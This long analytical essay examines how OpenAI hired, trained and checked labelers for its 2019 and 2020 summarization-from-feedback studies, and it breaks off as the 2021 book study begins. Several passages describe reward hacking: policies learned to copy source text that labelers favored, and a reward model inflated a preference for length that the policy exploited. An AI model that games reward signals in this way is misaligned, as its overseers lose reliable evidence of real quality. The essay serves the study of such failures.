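Another weakness of the win rates is that they came from the same pool of labelers whose picks had trained the models. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". A model can get a high win rate by learning to produce what the labelers pick, even if those picks don't reflect what the researchers care about.

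If labelers used copying as a shortcut for judging quality, they would have used it in the final comparisons too, which would have inflated the copying model's 96% win rate against the Reddit reference summaries. Having three people judge each post would not have helped if all three took the shortcut.

The researchers responded by printing samples so that readers could judge for themselves. They also defend the reference summaries on OpenAI's web page about the study, but they published no win rates based on their own choices, so readers can't tell how often the researchers would have preferred the references. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the InstructGPT project tested its models with a separate group of labelers who had produced no training data. Testing with new labelers can show whether a model has fitted the habits of particular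 people, but the new labelers may well share some of those habits.

### Tasks without a clear answer

The task was partly responsible for the low agreement, since even the researchers often disagreed with each other while trying to be consistent. Ziegler and colleagues point out that the outputs in a query often came from the same policy, so they were similar and many choices were close.

Close choices make it hard to tell a careful labeler from a careless one. Suppose researchers label 20 ordinary Reddit queries themselves and pass anyone who matches them on at least 10. Treating each query as an independent chance to match gives these pass rates:

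| The labeler matches the researchers on | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 25% of queries (random guessing) | 1% |
| 40% (about the rate for the 2019 labelers) | 24% |
| 60% (about the rate between researchers) | 87% |

Nearly everyone who guesses fails the test. But it also fails about one in eight people who are as good as the researchers, and passes about a quarter of those who agree with the researchers no more often than the 2019 labelers did. A longer test would separate the groups better, but the researchers would have to label more queries. Scale's unanimous items avoid most of this uncertainty, but they test labelers only on easy choices.

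Ziegler and colleagues doubt that the usual remedy for noisy labels, buying more and averaging them, would solve all the practical difficulties. They suggest instead asking labelers a clearer question, such as what is wrong with a summary or how to correct it. Two people might disagree about whether a missing fact is worse than a wrong name but still agree that both are real faults, so their work would be easier to check.

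One problem with the proposal is that "nothing wrong" would be the quickest answer, and for a copied summary it would often be defensible. Another is that someone would have to turn the descriptions into scores before a reward model could learn from them in the usual way. The 2019 paper doesn't test the idea, and the 2020 reward model was still trained on comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a related suggestion from 2022 to give labelers several written rules and collect a separate preference for each. Each question would be narrower, but the labels would still be comparisons.

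### Collecting labels in batches

The researchers' main remedy was to collect labels in batches. Labelers would first judge a large set of the starting model's outputs. The researchers would train a reward model on those labels, then keep it fixed while training the policy against it. Labelers would then judge a new set of outputs from the trained policy, and the cycle would repeat. The labels would still cover the policy's recent outputs, but each batch could take much longer than 30 minutes.

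Scale could use the extra time to go back to having several people check a task, and to discard a poor labeler's work before the reward model trained on it. It could also make new test items from the current policy's outputs, though the researchers don't mention this. The researchers also expected the software to be simpler, since an error in one part of the online system could stop everything. They had not tried batched training on summaries, but they cite a 2016 study of dialogue in which online and batched training performed about equally well in simulation. Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches the following year.

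After accidentally training a model overnight to write sexually explicit text, the researchers also suggested letting any labeler halt training, as Toyota workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord. This would have worked for the accident because the labelers knew the output was bad, but it would not have stopped the copying because they preferred it.

Collecting labels in batches has a similar limit. It gives people time to find labels that break the rules, but in 2019 the rules didn't mention copying, and the test answers came from the trusted labelers' picks. To correct a preference those labelers shared, the researchers would have had to compare more of the labels with their own judgments and explain the differences to the labelers.

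## How labelers were hired, trained and monitored for the 2020 study

Throughout the 2020 project, OpenAI's researchers compared labels with their own judgments and explained the differences to the labelers. According to OpenAI's web page about the study, they did this because labelers on the earlier project had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the quality of the trained models reflected this.

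Even when the choice isn't close, a labeler and a researcher may prefer different summaries because the labeler hurried, misunderstood the summary or the task, or wants something different from a summary. These problems need different remedies. For example, paying labelers to take their time won't help if they judge summaries by a different standard. Stiennon and colleagues describe their procedure in an appendix. They rarely say which problem a step addresses, but it is usually easy to infer.

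### Trying the task first

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed disagreements, and afterwards drafted instructions for a larger group.

This step mainly guards against misunderstanding, including the researchers' own. People who have never done a task tend not to know which questions their instructions need to answer. The discussions could also reveal differences in standards early enough for the researchers to rewrite the instructions before anyone had produced many labels.

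The researchers followed the same order on a smaller scale for a second task, in which labelers rated single summaries from 1 to 7. They rated some summaries themselves, wrote instructions, had a few labelers try the task, and then brought in more people. They also updated the instructions to answer common questions from the first few labelers.

### Hiring and paid training

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling services, Lionbridge and Scale AI. Scale had supplied all the labels in 2019. For the 2020 study, OpenAI took over training and checking the labelers, using a website it had built for the purpose. In an optional, anonymous survey that 21 labelers answered, 45% gave their nationality as American and 30% as Filipino, and most had a university degree.

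New labelers started with paid work on a shared set of summaries. After some of the comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Without the explanation, a labeler could draw the wrong lesson. Suppose a labeler prefers the summary of the gymnastics post that asks whether it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA", and learns only that the researchers chose the other, shorter summary. The labeler might conclude that the researchers like short summaries. The explanation would be that the man is worried about his age rather than where he lives.

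Labelers stayed on only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The agreement requirement screens out people with any of the three problems. The project was also trying to prevent haste, but OpenAI paid by the hour, so a very slow labeler was expensive.

Stiennon and colleagues don't report either threshold, the share of recruits who failed, or agreement rates before and after training, so it's unclear how much the training changed people's judgments and how much the test selected people who already shared the researchers' taste. This matters to anyone planning a similar project who must decide whether to spend money on teaching or on testing more candidates.

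### Reading the summary before the post

After the 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that labelers could work quickly by checking mainly for copied text. In the 2020 study, labelers earned the same hourly wage however many comparisons they completed, so working faster earned them nothing extra, though they could still hurry out of boredom.

The routine also made it harder for labelers to rush. Before seeing a post, they read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant. The researchers called these notes "naive interpretations" and found that they revealed ambiguities that a labeler might miss after reading the post, when it is easy to fill in gaps without noticing.

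Stiennon and colleagues include a completed comparison in the guide to their published data. The post is by a driver in the Netherlands whose car was hit at an intersection. He thinks the other driver was speeding and wants to know how to get an investigation. A model's summary mentions jammed doors and "driving way faster than usual" but leaves out who was driving fast. The labeler's note on it was "Was the accident caused by driving fast." The reference summary is clearer about the speeding and the investigation, but the labeler's note on that one was "Unclear what happened." After reading the post, the labeler chose the reference summary, with a confidence value of 8. (Labelers could edit their notes afterwards, so the published notes may not always be first impressions.)

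The notes probably also worked against copying, although the paper doesn't give this as a reason for them. Labelers didn't have the post at this stage, so they couldn't check for copied text. Copied sentences can also be hard to understand out of context. For example, the gymnastics post opens with "Title said just about all of it", which would leave a labeler with very little to write down.

Labelers then compared the two summaries on a 9-point scale, which ran from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was. The reward model's loss uses only the choice, but the researchers used the confidence values to decide which of several trained reward models was best. For this decision, they used only labels above a confidence threshold, set for each labeler, above which they expected that person to agree with them 80% of the time. They estimated each threshold from comparisons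 that both they and the labeler had made.

Setting the threshold separately for each labeler avoids a problem from 2019, when good labelers often used the same rating scale differently, so one person's 7 might be as reliable as another's 9. The researchers still trained on the less confident labels, which helped, though less than the confident ones.

The website let labelers explain a decision or raise a concern about a question. These notes let researchers tell whether a labeler who made an odd choice had misread the post or had weighed the summaries' faults differently.

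### Checking labelers against each other and the researchers

Most comparisons went to only one labeler, which made bad work hard to notice. About 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions therefore came from a shared pool. The researchers used agreement rates on these questions as a rough measure of quality and showed labelers cases where they had disagreed with others.

A labeler with 1,000 completed comparisons would have 100 to 200 in common with other people. At an agreement rate near 70%, the standard error is then 3 to 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a labeler who agrees 60% of the time from one who agrees 80% of the time, but not to rank labelers of similar quality. Unlike Scale's test items, these comparisons don't require anyone to know the right answer in advance, so the pool can include difficult ones.

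The shared pool is good for finding labelers who hurry or misunderstand the task, because their choices differ from everyone else's. It can't reveal when many labelers depart from the researchers' standard in the same way. If all the labelers had rewarded copying, for example, they would have agreed with one another and looked reliable.

To find errors that labelers shared, the researchers occasionally did the task themselves and calculated how often each labeler agreed with them. The 2019 project also had some checks against the researchers' labels, but in 2020 the researchers could discuss what they found directly with labelers. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and sometimes had one-on-one video calls about points of disagreement. Unlike an agreement rate, a call can show whether a labeler missed a sentence in the post or considers a missing fact worse than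 a wrong one.

Labelers also discussed difficult comparisons with each other in the chat room. Such discussion can bring labelers closer to the researchers' standard or spread one labeler's mistaken rule to others. Labelers will agree with each other more often in both cases, which is another reason to treat agreement with the researchers as the more important measure.

Good labelers stayed for the whole project, and OpenAI dismissed those who performed worst. The paper doesn't report how many labelers OpenAI dismissed or how poor their work had to be.

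### Accuracy in third place

Labelers on the Reddit task received a general description of Reddit, a table translating its slang, an example comparison and sample naive interpretations. The instructions also listed six qualities of a good summary, with more weight on those near the top. The table below uses these qualities to assess the lead-3 summary of the gymnastics post. The 2019 labelers had preferred copied summaries of this kind to reference summaries.

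| Quality, in order of weight | Question for the labeler | First three sentences of the gymnastics post |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | Does it represent the post well? | Partly. They include the man's wish to do gymnastics but not his worry about his age. |
| Clarity | Is it easy to read and clearly expressed? | Not entirely. They begin by referring to a title the reader can't see. |
| Accuracy | Does it contain the same information as the post? | Partly. Every statement comes from the post, but the main question is missing. |
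| Purpose | Does it serve the same purpose? | No. He is asking for advice, and they don't ask for any. |
| Conciseness | Is it short and to the point? | No. They run to 56 words, and the shortest summary of the post on OpenAI's page has 20. |
| Style | Is it in the style of the post? | Yes. |

None of the six questions mentions copying, and the last slightly favors it, since copied text is always in the style of the original. But copying loses most of the advantage it had under the 2019 instructions. Those instructions didn't rank the qualities of a good summary, and for Reddit posts they named only one fault, added information, which a copied summary never has. Under the 2020 criteria, a labeler should first ask whether the summary represents the post, and can't answer that just by checking that its sentences appear in the post.

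The 2020 definition of accuracy is also broader. It is based on whether a summary contains "the same information as the longer post", so a true summary that leaves out most of the post falls short. The separate instructions for rating summaries from 1 to 7 split this definition into accuracy, which concerns false or unsupported statements, and coverage, which concerns missing information.

Any detail that wasn't in the text, however small, limited a summary's accuracy score to 5. In one published rating, a labeler gave that score to the reference summary of a football article. The summary put Newcastle 13th in the table, but the article doesn't mention the club's position, and the labeler wrote "13th??" in the notes. The labeler gave the summary a 3 overall, partly because it didn't properly explain the match or the sending-off.

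The ranking would probably do less to discourage copying from news articles, because their first sentences often contain the essence. The researchers collected their training comparisons only on Reddit posts, so this didn't affect training. When labelers rated news summaries, the researchers asked them to put less weight on smooth writing and on matching the article's intent.

According to the instructions, there are no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and labelers will learn how to do this from practice and feedback. The written criteria were therefore only part of the standard, and a project that copied them without the feedback would miss the part that is harder to reproduce.

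### Seven labelers and a wedding dress

Labelers split 4 to 3 on the wedding-dress comparison, a good test of the ranking. The broad summary covers the woman's supposed doubts about trying on dresses and her trouble with the bridal party, while the accurate one covers only her fear of becoming a "blubbering baby" and offending her mother-in-law.

The broad summary captures the essence better because it covers two of her current problems. Neither summary mentions that her mother left when she was 14, which is why she dreads the shopping trip. The broad summary is also clearer, since someone who read only the other one wouldn't learn that there is a wedding. It is less accurate, because it mentions doubts about trying on dresses that aren't in the post.

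Purpose doesn't help much, because she writes that she isn't sure whether she is asking for advice or just ranting. The accurate summary is shorter and closer to her style, and it nearly copies one sentence in the post, where she worries about "turning into that blubbering baby and offending her".

A labeler who followed the printed order would probably choose the broad summary, as four of the seven did. But its mistake concerns the poster's main worry, so a labeler could reasonably decide that it fails on essence too. The 2019 instructions would have favored the near-copy more clearly, because the broad summary includes something that isn't in the post. Putting essence first makes near-copies less attractive, but it also lets labelers accept some errors for better coverage.

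Neither haste nor misunderstanding is needed to explain the split. Careful people who had read everything could still weigh the faults differently. Two of the seven labelers picked at random would agree only 43% of the time, and if the comparison had gone to a single labeler, as most did, the dataset would have recorded one answer with no sign of the disagreement. The researchers could have brought labelers closer together by explaining which choice they preferred, but they don't report their own choice. (The paper is also inconsistent about the source of the summaries: the caption attributes them to a supervised model and the text to a model trained on human feedback.)

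### Large batches and changing standards

The researchers now sent labels to the reward model in large batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended, instead of while the policy was training. This gave them time to find hurried or confused work before training a model on it. According to the paper's label counts, the four successive generations of reward models used about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, with each set including all the earlier ones.

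Stiennon and colleagues write that they had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to include in the batches and chose what seemed best at the time. They also write that their quality procedures became more rigorous as the project went on. The second generation of reward models already used about two thirds of the final training labels, so much of the data probably comes from before the procedures reached their final form.

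A long project also risks what the researchers call labeler drift. As new people join and experienced ones get used to the task, the group's standard may gradually change. Labels from different batches would then reflect different standards, and a later model might seem better or worse only because the labelers had changed.

To detect this, the researchers included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and the reference summaries in most batches, and tracked how often labelers preferred each kind. If the models and posts are similar, a change in that rate suggests that the labelers have changed. The researchers found that the rate stayed roughly constant, allowing for noise, but didn't publish the figures.

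The check was probably more sensitive at some times than at others. The supervised model changed several times during the project, so rates were comparable only between batches that used the same version. The final training data includes 12,779 comparisons between one version and the references, but only 438 between another version and the references. With 438 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so a shift of 4 points could easily be mistaken for noise.

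Some kinds of drift would also leave the rate unchanged. If labelers had begun to favor whole copied sentences, the check might have missed it, because neither kind of summary is likely to contain many. A preference that labelers had held from the beginning wouldn't appear as a change. To catch either problem, the researchers still relied on comparing the labelers' labels with their own.

### What the care cost

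The training set took thousands of labeler hours and significant researcher time. Stiennon and colleagues call this expensive compared with earlier work, but they don't give the exact number of labeler hours, the hourly wage or the time researchers spent.

The 64,832 comparisons would have taken just under two minutes each if labelers spent 2,000 hours on them, or between four and five minutes each if they spent 5,000. In that time a labeler had to read two summaries, write down what each seemed to mean, read the post and make a choice. The time per comparison could be lower, since the paper doesn't specify whether the hours include training and calls. In 2019 OpenAI had asked Scale for 5,000 labels an hour, a rate that would have produced the same number of labels in about 13 hours.

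The researchers left out a fair comparison with ordinary supervised training because they considered it too expensive. Labelers would have had to spend about as much time writing good summaries for a model to imitate as they spent judging summaries.

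## What the 2020 study achieved and how much of it labeler training explains

By the end of the 2020 project, OpenAI's labelers agreed with its researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The labelers also preferred the trained models' summaries to those written by Reddit users, and the models did not mostly copy from the source text, as the 2019 models had. OpenAI changed much else between the two studies, so labeler training may not explain all of these results.

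### Agreement with the researchers

The best-known agreement figures come from pairs of summaries by a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters, because the researchers had labeled more of those than of any other kind. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers agreed with researchers on these pairs 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time (the margins are one standard error). The 4-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it doesn't show that labelers matched the researchers better than the researchers matched each other.

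Agreement varied with the labeler and the comparison. The least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same feedback-trained policy. The most proficient agreed about 85% of the time on the easiest, which compared a supervised model's summary with the reference. The estimated average for the reward model's training data, with more weight on labelers who did more work, is 73 ± 3%. This is a better guide than 77% to the quality of the labels the models learned from.

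In 2019, chance-corrected agreement on Reddit summaries was 0.17 between researchers and labelers and 0.48 among researchers. In 2020, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time across the training data, and researchers agreed with each other at the same rate on the narrower set, which corresponds to 0.46 after correcting for chance. The 2019 figures come from choices among four summaries and the 2020 figures from choices between two, so they aren't fully comparable even after the correction. But both groups in 2019 faced the same choices, and no similar gap between researchers and labelers remained in 2020.

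The 2019 labelers agreed with one another 8 percentage points more often than with the researchers, which hinted that they shared a preference the researchers lacked. In the 2020 training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and with researchers 73%. A strong preference shared only by the labelers would have made them agree with each other more often than with the researchers, but a preference that affected only a few comparisons could still have been present.

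On the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries, however, the rates fit together oddly. Labelers agreed with each other only 68.6% of the time, so they agreed with researchers more often than either group agreed internally. Suppose that everyone in a group has the same odds of picking a given summary, and that people pick independently. With $L$ for labelers and $R$ for researchers, the chance-corrected rates then obey

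$$c_{LR} \le \sqrt{c_{LL}\, c_{RR}} = \sqrt{0.37 \times 0.46} \approx 0.41$$

which allows an agreement rate of at most 71% between the groups. Even if the researchers' true rate were 81%, two standard errors above the estimate, the limit would be 74%. The likeliest explanation is that the three rates come from different mixtures of people and comparisons. The researchers may have labeled more of the same pairs as the better labelers, for example, or the few researchers involved may have had stable differences in taste. Either way, the 77% figure probably flatters the labelers somewhat.

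The researchers' own agreement rate rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have improved their judgment, for example by pointing out a line of the post that one of them had missed. But the figure could also reflect conformity, since two people who have settled on an answer will both give it, right or wrong, and one of them may simply have given in. Separating these explanations would require measuring agreement on new comparisons after the discussions and asking someone who hadn't taken part which answers were better, but the researchers report neither.

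Feedback to labelers raises the same question. That question hardly matters for the study, because the researchers defined a good summary by their own judgment, so a labeler who adopts their view is doing the job. It matters more to anyone who wants summaries that readers in general would find better. Some of what labelers learned, such as how to weigh a small error against missing information, may have no right answer beyond the group's convention.

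### The researchers leaned toward copied wording too

In 2019, OpenAI cited labelers' preference for copied sentences as an example of a preference that didn't match the researchers' own. The contrast is less sharp in the 2020 data. Stiennon's team measured copying as the share of adjacent word pairs in a summary that also occur, in the same order, in the source. They then checked how often people had chosen the summary with more copying, and did the same for other simple rules and for their reward models. Their results below are for summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model.

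| Rule or judge | Same choice as a researcher | Same choice as a labeler |
|---|---|---|
| A labeler | 77.7 ± 2.1% | 68.6 ± 1.7% |
| Larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 78.0 ± 3.9% | 70.8 ± 1.8% |
| Smaller reward model (1.3 billion) | 72.2 ± 4.5% | 65.8 ± 2.0% |
| Pick the summary with more copying | 62.3 ± 4.1% | 58.0 ± 1.2% |
| Pick the one closer to the reference (ROUGE) | 59.1 ± 4.2% | 57.7 ± 1.3% |
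| Pick the longer one | 55.5 ± 4.3% | 54.4 ± 1.3% |

The researchers chose the summary with more copied wording 62% of the time, three standard errors above chance. Copying predicted their choices at least as well as it predicted the labelers' choices, though the 4-point difference is within the margin of error. The researchers' figure is higher than the labelers' in every row, as would be expected if labelers applied roughly the same standard as the researchers but made more random mistakes.

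Labelers who choose the more accurate summary will often choose the one that copies more, even without meaning to, especially when the models reword badly, as they did in 2019. Favoring copied text therefore isn't necessarily an error. If the 2019 labelers went wrong, it was probably by taking a reasonable preference too far.

A rate of 62% is still a slight preference, and the measure counts pairs of words, some of which even a thorough rewording will share with the source. The rate is weak evidence of how the researchers would have judged three sentences copied from the top of a Reddit post.

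The lean also weakened in other tests. Copying matched labelers' choices 56.4 ± 0.6% of the time for the larger supervised model and 52.7 ± 2.1% for the larger feedback-trained one. That could mean that copying matters less once a model rewords accurately. But labelers also agreed with each other less on the feedback-trained model's summaries, about 60% of the time, so any rule would have had trouble predicting them. On news summaries, labelers agreed with each other 67% of the time, while copying matched their choices 49.6 ± 1.4% of the time, no better than a coin toss. These labelers had clear preferences about news summaries, and the amount of copying wasn't one of them. (The summaries came from a model trained on news references, and such models copy heavily, so in many pairs both summaries may have been mostly copied.)

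### What the models achieved

The main test compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with the reference summaries. The feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%.

Part of this came from length. According to OpenAI, labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write the longest ones the rules allowed. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula to the labelers' choices using two pieces of information, the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. In symbols it amounts to

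$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(q_A - q_B + b\,\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

where $q$ is a quality score for each source, $\ell$ is the length of the summary and $b$ measures how much labelers reward length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the estimated preference at the same length. For the larger model this came to about 65%, so most of the advantage over the references survived. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

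The reward model appears to have exaggerated labelers' preference for longer summaries. Stiennon's team asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits. When the edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper's text and table differ). When the edit made a summary longer, the reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, as often as people preferred it. This resembles what happened with copying in 2019, on a smaller scale, and it happened with trained labelers. The 48-token limit kept the policy from exploiting the exaggerated preference further.

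On the seven-point scale, labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger feedback-trained model's summaries, compared with 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of the references. The biggest improvement was in coverage. Many references are hasty notes by the people who wrote the posts, so beating them is a lower standard than writing as well as a careful person could, as OpenAI acknowledges.

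OpenAI's own labelers judged these tests, just as the 2019 labelers had judged the models they trained. The 2020 study added a check on the labelers, who agreed with researchers 73 ± 3% of the time in the main test. If the two groups disagreed on 27 of 100 comparisons and labelers preferred the model in 61, researchers could have preferred it in anywhere from 34 to 88. For the researchers to have preferred the references overall, the labeler must have chosen the model and the researcher the reference in more than 19 of those 27 disagreements. Such a lopsided split seems unlikely given how often the two groups agreed, though the researchers could have ruled it out by publishing their own win rate.

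The copying figures are less extreme than those of 2019. The table gives the average share of word pairs that each model copied from its source.

| Summaries from | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, 1.3 billion parameters | 66.7% | 76.3% |
| Pretrained model, 6.7 billion | 61.4% | 76.2% |
| Supervised on Reddit, 1.3 billion | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 48.9% | 56.9% |
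| Feedback-trained, 1.3 billion | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| Feedback-trained, 6.7 billion | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| News reference summaries | not reported | 36.8% |

Most of the reduction in copying on Reddit happened before the labelers' choices were used. Training on Reddit reference summaries cut copying by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger. Training on the labelers' choices then raised it by 4 points in the smaller model and lowered it by 3 in the larger.

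These percentages aren't comparable with the 2019 ones, which counted whole sentences. A summary can take half its word pairs from a post without repeating any full sentence. In one of the paper's random samples, a woman says in her title that her boyfriend is neglecting his studies and their relationship because of a video game. The larger feedback-trained model reused most of the title and added, "What can I do to get him to stop?" The labeler gave the summary 7 out of 7.

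### Lead-3 beats the news references again

The trained labelers reproduced one of the most suspicious results of 2019 by rating lead-3 above the reference summaries of news articles. Stiennon's team checked a sample of these judgments and found them reasonable.

One of the paper's random samples is an article about a Dutch company that hired pole-dancing robots to draw visitors to an event in London. The reference summary says that the robots are made of old car parts, have security cameras for heads and first appeared in an artist's show. It mentions neither the company nor the event, and the labeler gave it 3 out of 7. Lead-3 begins with a sentence about other technology shows but then mentions the company, the event and the robots, and it received a 7. A reader who had seen the headline would have understood the reference summary, but the labelers were supposed to judge the summary for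 someone who had read nothing else.

Cases like this account for most of lead-3's overall lead of 0.69 points over the references. Leaving out the 20 judgments that put lead-3 ahead by 3 points or more would shrink that lead by about half a point. The reference was ahead by a similar margin in only 7 of the 143 cases in the sample.

The researchers checked by reading the labelers' explanations and judging whether they made sense, which is an easier test to pass than rating the summaries blind and comparing scores. Still, they found specific faults in the references, namely missing key points and added information.

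This weakens the part of the 2019 diagnosis that took labelers' rejection of the news references as a sign of careless labeling. By 2020, OpenAI's researchers, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, agreed that a careful labeler could prefer the first three sentences of a news article. The audit shows that there were good reasons for this preference, but it can't show that the 2019 labelers chose for those reasons.

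The audit doesn't change the rest of the diagnosis. The 2019 models did copy, and the researchers did disagree with the labelers much more than with each other. That second result came from Reddit data and has nothing to do with news references. The audit also doesn't affect the Reddit comparison, in which lead-3 beat the references by 97 to 3.

On Reddit, the trained labelers behaved quite differently and did not appear to use copying as a shortcut for quality. For three posts, the paper includes ratings of a summary made of the post's first two sentences. In one post, a young man describes several dates and wonders whether he needs to ask the girl if they are a couple. The first two sentences cover how they met and their first date, and the labeler gave them 7 for accuracy but 1 overall. The other two opening-sentence summaries also got 7 for accuracy, with overall scores of 3 and 2, while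 the reference summaries for the three posts received 6, 6 and 7.

Three posts are only an illustration, but the reward models provide a broader test. The larger model scored the reference above lead-3 on 56% of Reddit posts, and the smaller one did so on 63%. The 2019 result was a majority vote of three labelers, so it has to be converted to a single labeler's rate before the two years can be compared. If each labeler picks lead-3 about 90% of the time, the majority picks it 97% of the time. The odds in favor of lead-3 were therefore about 9 to 1 for a single labeler in 2019 and about 0.8 to 1 by the larger reward model's estimate in 2020, a more than tenfold change.

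The researchers had filtered the references by length, which improved them and explains some of that change. But the reward model's scores imply that the discarded summaries were only about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred, far too little to account for a tenfold change. This estimate is rough, because it relies on a model's predictions of what labelers would choose and because the 2020 posts came from a narrower set of forums, where the openings of posts may make worse summaries. Even so, it is the best evidence in either paper that the labelers' judgments of copied text had changed.

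### What else changed between the two studies

A reader who summarized OpenAI's study for an online forum listed several ways it differed from earlier work, starting with the effort put into data quality.

| Change | 2019 | 2020 | Did either study test it separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Yes: the larger 2020 policy did better |
| Starting point | Mostly GPT-2 without summary training | Supervised model | Yes: whole-sentence copying on Reddit was 71% without it and 6% with it |
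| Length of summaries | 55 to 75 tokens | Under 48 tokens | No |
| Reddit data | Little filtering | Selected forums, references of 24 to 48 tokens | No |
| Texts used for training labels | Reddit and news | Reddit only | No |
| Collection | Online | Large batches | No |
| Options per comparison | Four | Two | No |
| Value network | Shared with the policy | Separate | Yes: the separate network earned more reward |
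| Labelers | Scale's freelancers | About 80 contractors, trained and monitored by OpenAI | No |

The value network is the part of the reinforcement learning algorithm that predicts a summary's final score while the policy is still generating it. The table omits the number of labels because it hardly changed, from 60,000 in the largest 2019 runs to just under 65,000 in 2020.

The starting point matters most for copying. The combined model that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 started from a supervised model and copied only 6% of its Reddit sentences whole. The 2019 labelers' feedback could therefore produce a policy that seldom copied, as long as training started from one that seldom copied. Every policy in the 2020 study started from such a model. No one trained a policy from a plain language model on the 2020 labels, so it is unknown whether that policy would also have learned to copy.

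But the supervised start did not change what the labelers wanted. They preferred the copying model's summaries to the combined model's on 80% of Reddit posts. A well-trained labeler might have made the same choices, because the copied summaries were accurate much more often and a reworded summary should win only if it is accurate.

OpenAI attributes part of the 2020 study's success to larger policies and reward models, and its experiments support this. Each doubling of the reward model's size raised its accuracy in predicting labelers' choices by about 1.8 percentage points. Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters is about three doublings, so at that rate it would add 5 to 6 points even with the same labels.

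The 2019 length rule may also have encouraged copying. The policy had to produce at least 55 tokens, and copying one or two sentences from the source was a safe way to reach that length. The 2020 limit of 48 tokens would often have been too short for three whole sentences. Neither paper tests whether these length rules affected copying.

The two studies barely overlap on news, because OpenAI didn't repeat the 2019 training on news labels, which had produced the most copying. Instead, it had policies trained on Reddit posts summarize news articles, partly because the lead-3 baseline was so strong on news that there was little to gain. Labelers rated the larger feedback-trained policy's news summaries 5.25 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.41 for the supervised model it started from and 5.54 for the reference summaries.

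According to OpenAI's web page, this policy's summaries rate higher than the news references at equal length. The policy's summaries averaged 175 characters, and the references 314. According to the paper's estimates, an extra 100 characters went with an extra 0.87 points, so the policy's score at 314 characters would be about 6.5. But its summaries varied in length by only about 30 characters either way, so this estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the lengths it usually wrote.

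The effect of collecting labels in batches is equally unclear. One peer reviewer of OpenAI's paper asked whether the researchers had tested their preference for batches over online collection. Another wanted the 2019 method included as a baseline, called the account of the improvements vague, and said a close relationship with labelers couldn't count as a good contribution. This reviewer later raised the paper's score from 2 to 6. The published paper compares feedback-trained models with supervised ones but not with a model trained by the 2019 method.

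### What to credit to the labelers' training

The clearest case is the labelers' higher agreement with researchers, which probably came from the way OpenAI found and managed its labelers. A larger policy can't by itself make a labeler choose as a researcher would. Easier comparisons could have raised agreement, but they should also have raised agreement between researchers, which stayed about the same after correction for chance.

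Besides being trained, the labelers in the 2020 study passed a test, earned an hourly wage, followed different instructions and chose between two summaries instead of four. Stiennon's team attribute the high agreement to their procedure as a whole and had no untrained labelers for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much of the agreement came from training.

The changed view of opening sentences on Reddit is the next result that labeler training may explain. The change fits the instructions, which put a summary's essence ahead of its accuracy, and the filtering of references doesn't seem large enough to explain it. The evidence is indirect, though, and the change of forums may have contributed.

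There is much less reason to credit the labelers with the fall in copying. Training on the 2019 labelers' feedback had already produced a model that rarely copied from Reddit posts, and the 2020 models learned to use their own wording mostly in the supervised step. Labeler training may have kept feedback from increasing copying, and the larger model did copy slightly less after feedback. But even with the 2019 labelers, feedback raised whole-sentence copying on Reddit only from 3% to 6% in the model with a supervised start.

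The victory over the supervised models isn't specific to trained labelers either. In 2019, a model trained on the old labels beat a supervised model on 97% of Reddit posts, a more lopsided result than any in the 2020 study, but the researchers didn't believe it. In 2020 the labelers' choices agreed with the researchers' own as often as could be expected, so the researchers found a win rate of 61% more convincing than the earlier 97%. Whatever the work on labelers did to the model, its most useful effect for OpenAI may have been to make experimental results believable.

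Isolating the effect of labeler training on the models would take an experiment that neither study ran. Trained and untrained labelers would judge the same pairs of summaries, the researchers would train one reward model and one policy on each set of labels, and people who knew neither group would compare the results. A simpler test was possible in 2020 because the 2019 team had published some of its labels. The new labelers could have judged the same sets of four summaries, and any change in how often they picked the copied ones would have come only from the labelers and their instructions.

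## Labeling summaries of whole books in 2021

A labeler can compare two summaries of a Reddit post in a few minutes. OpenAI's next summarization project used books, mostly novels, which took labelers more than 12 hours on average to read. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues estimate in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that reading a whole book and writing a summary takes over 50 times as long as one of the shorter tasks they gave labelers instead. In the time the labelers spent on about 100,000 short tasks, they could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

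The researchers chose books because summaries of them take a long time to judge. They wanted to practice supervising models on work that people can't easily evaluate, a problem known as scalable oversight.

### Cutting a book into about 220 tasks

A program first cuts the book into passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the model summarizes the result as if it were another passage. This continues until one summary is left. An average book takes four rounds:

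| Round | Tasks per book | Text to summarize | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
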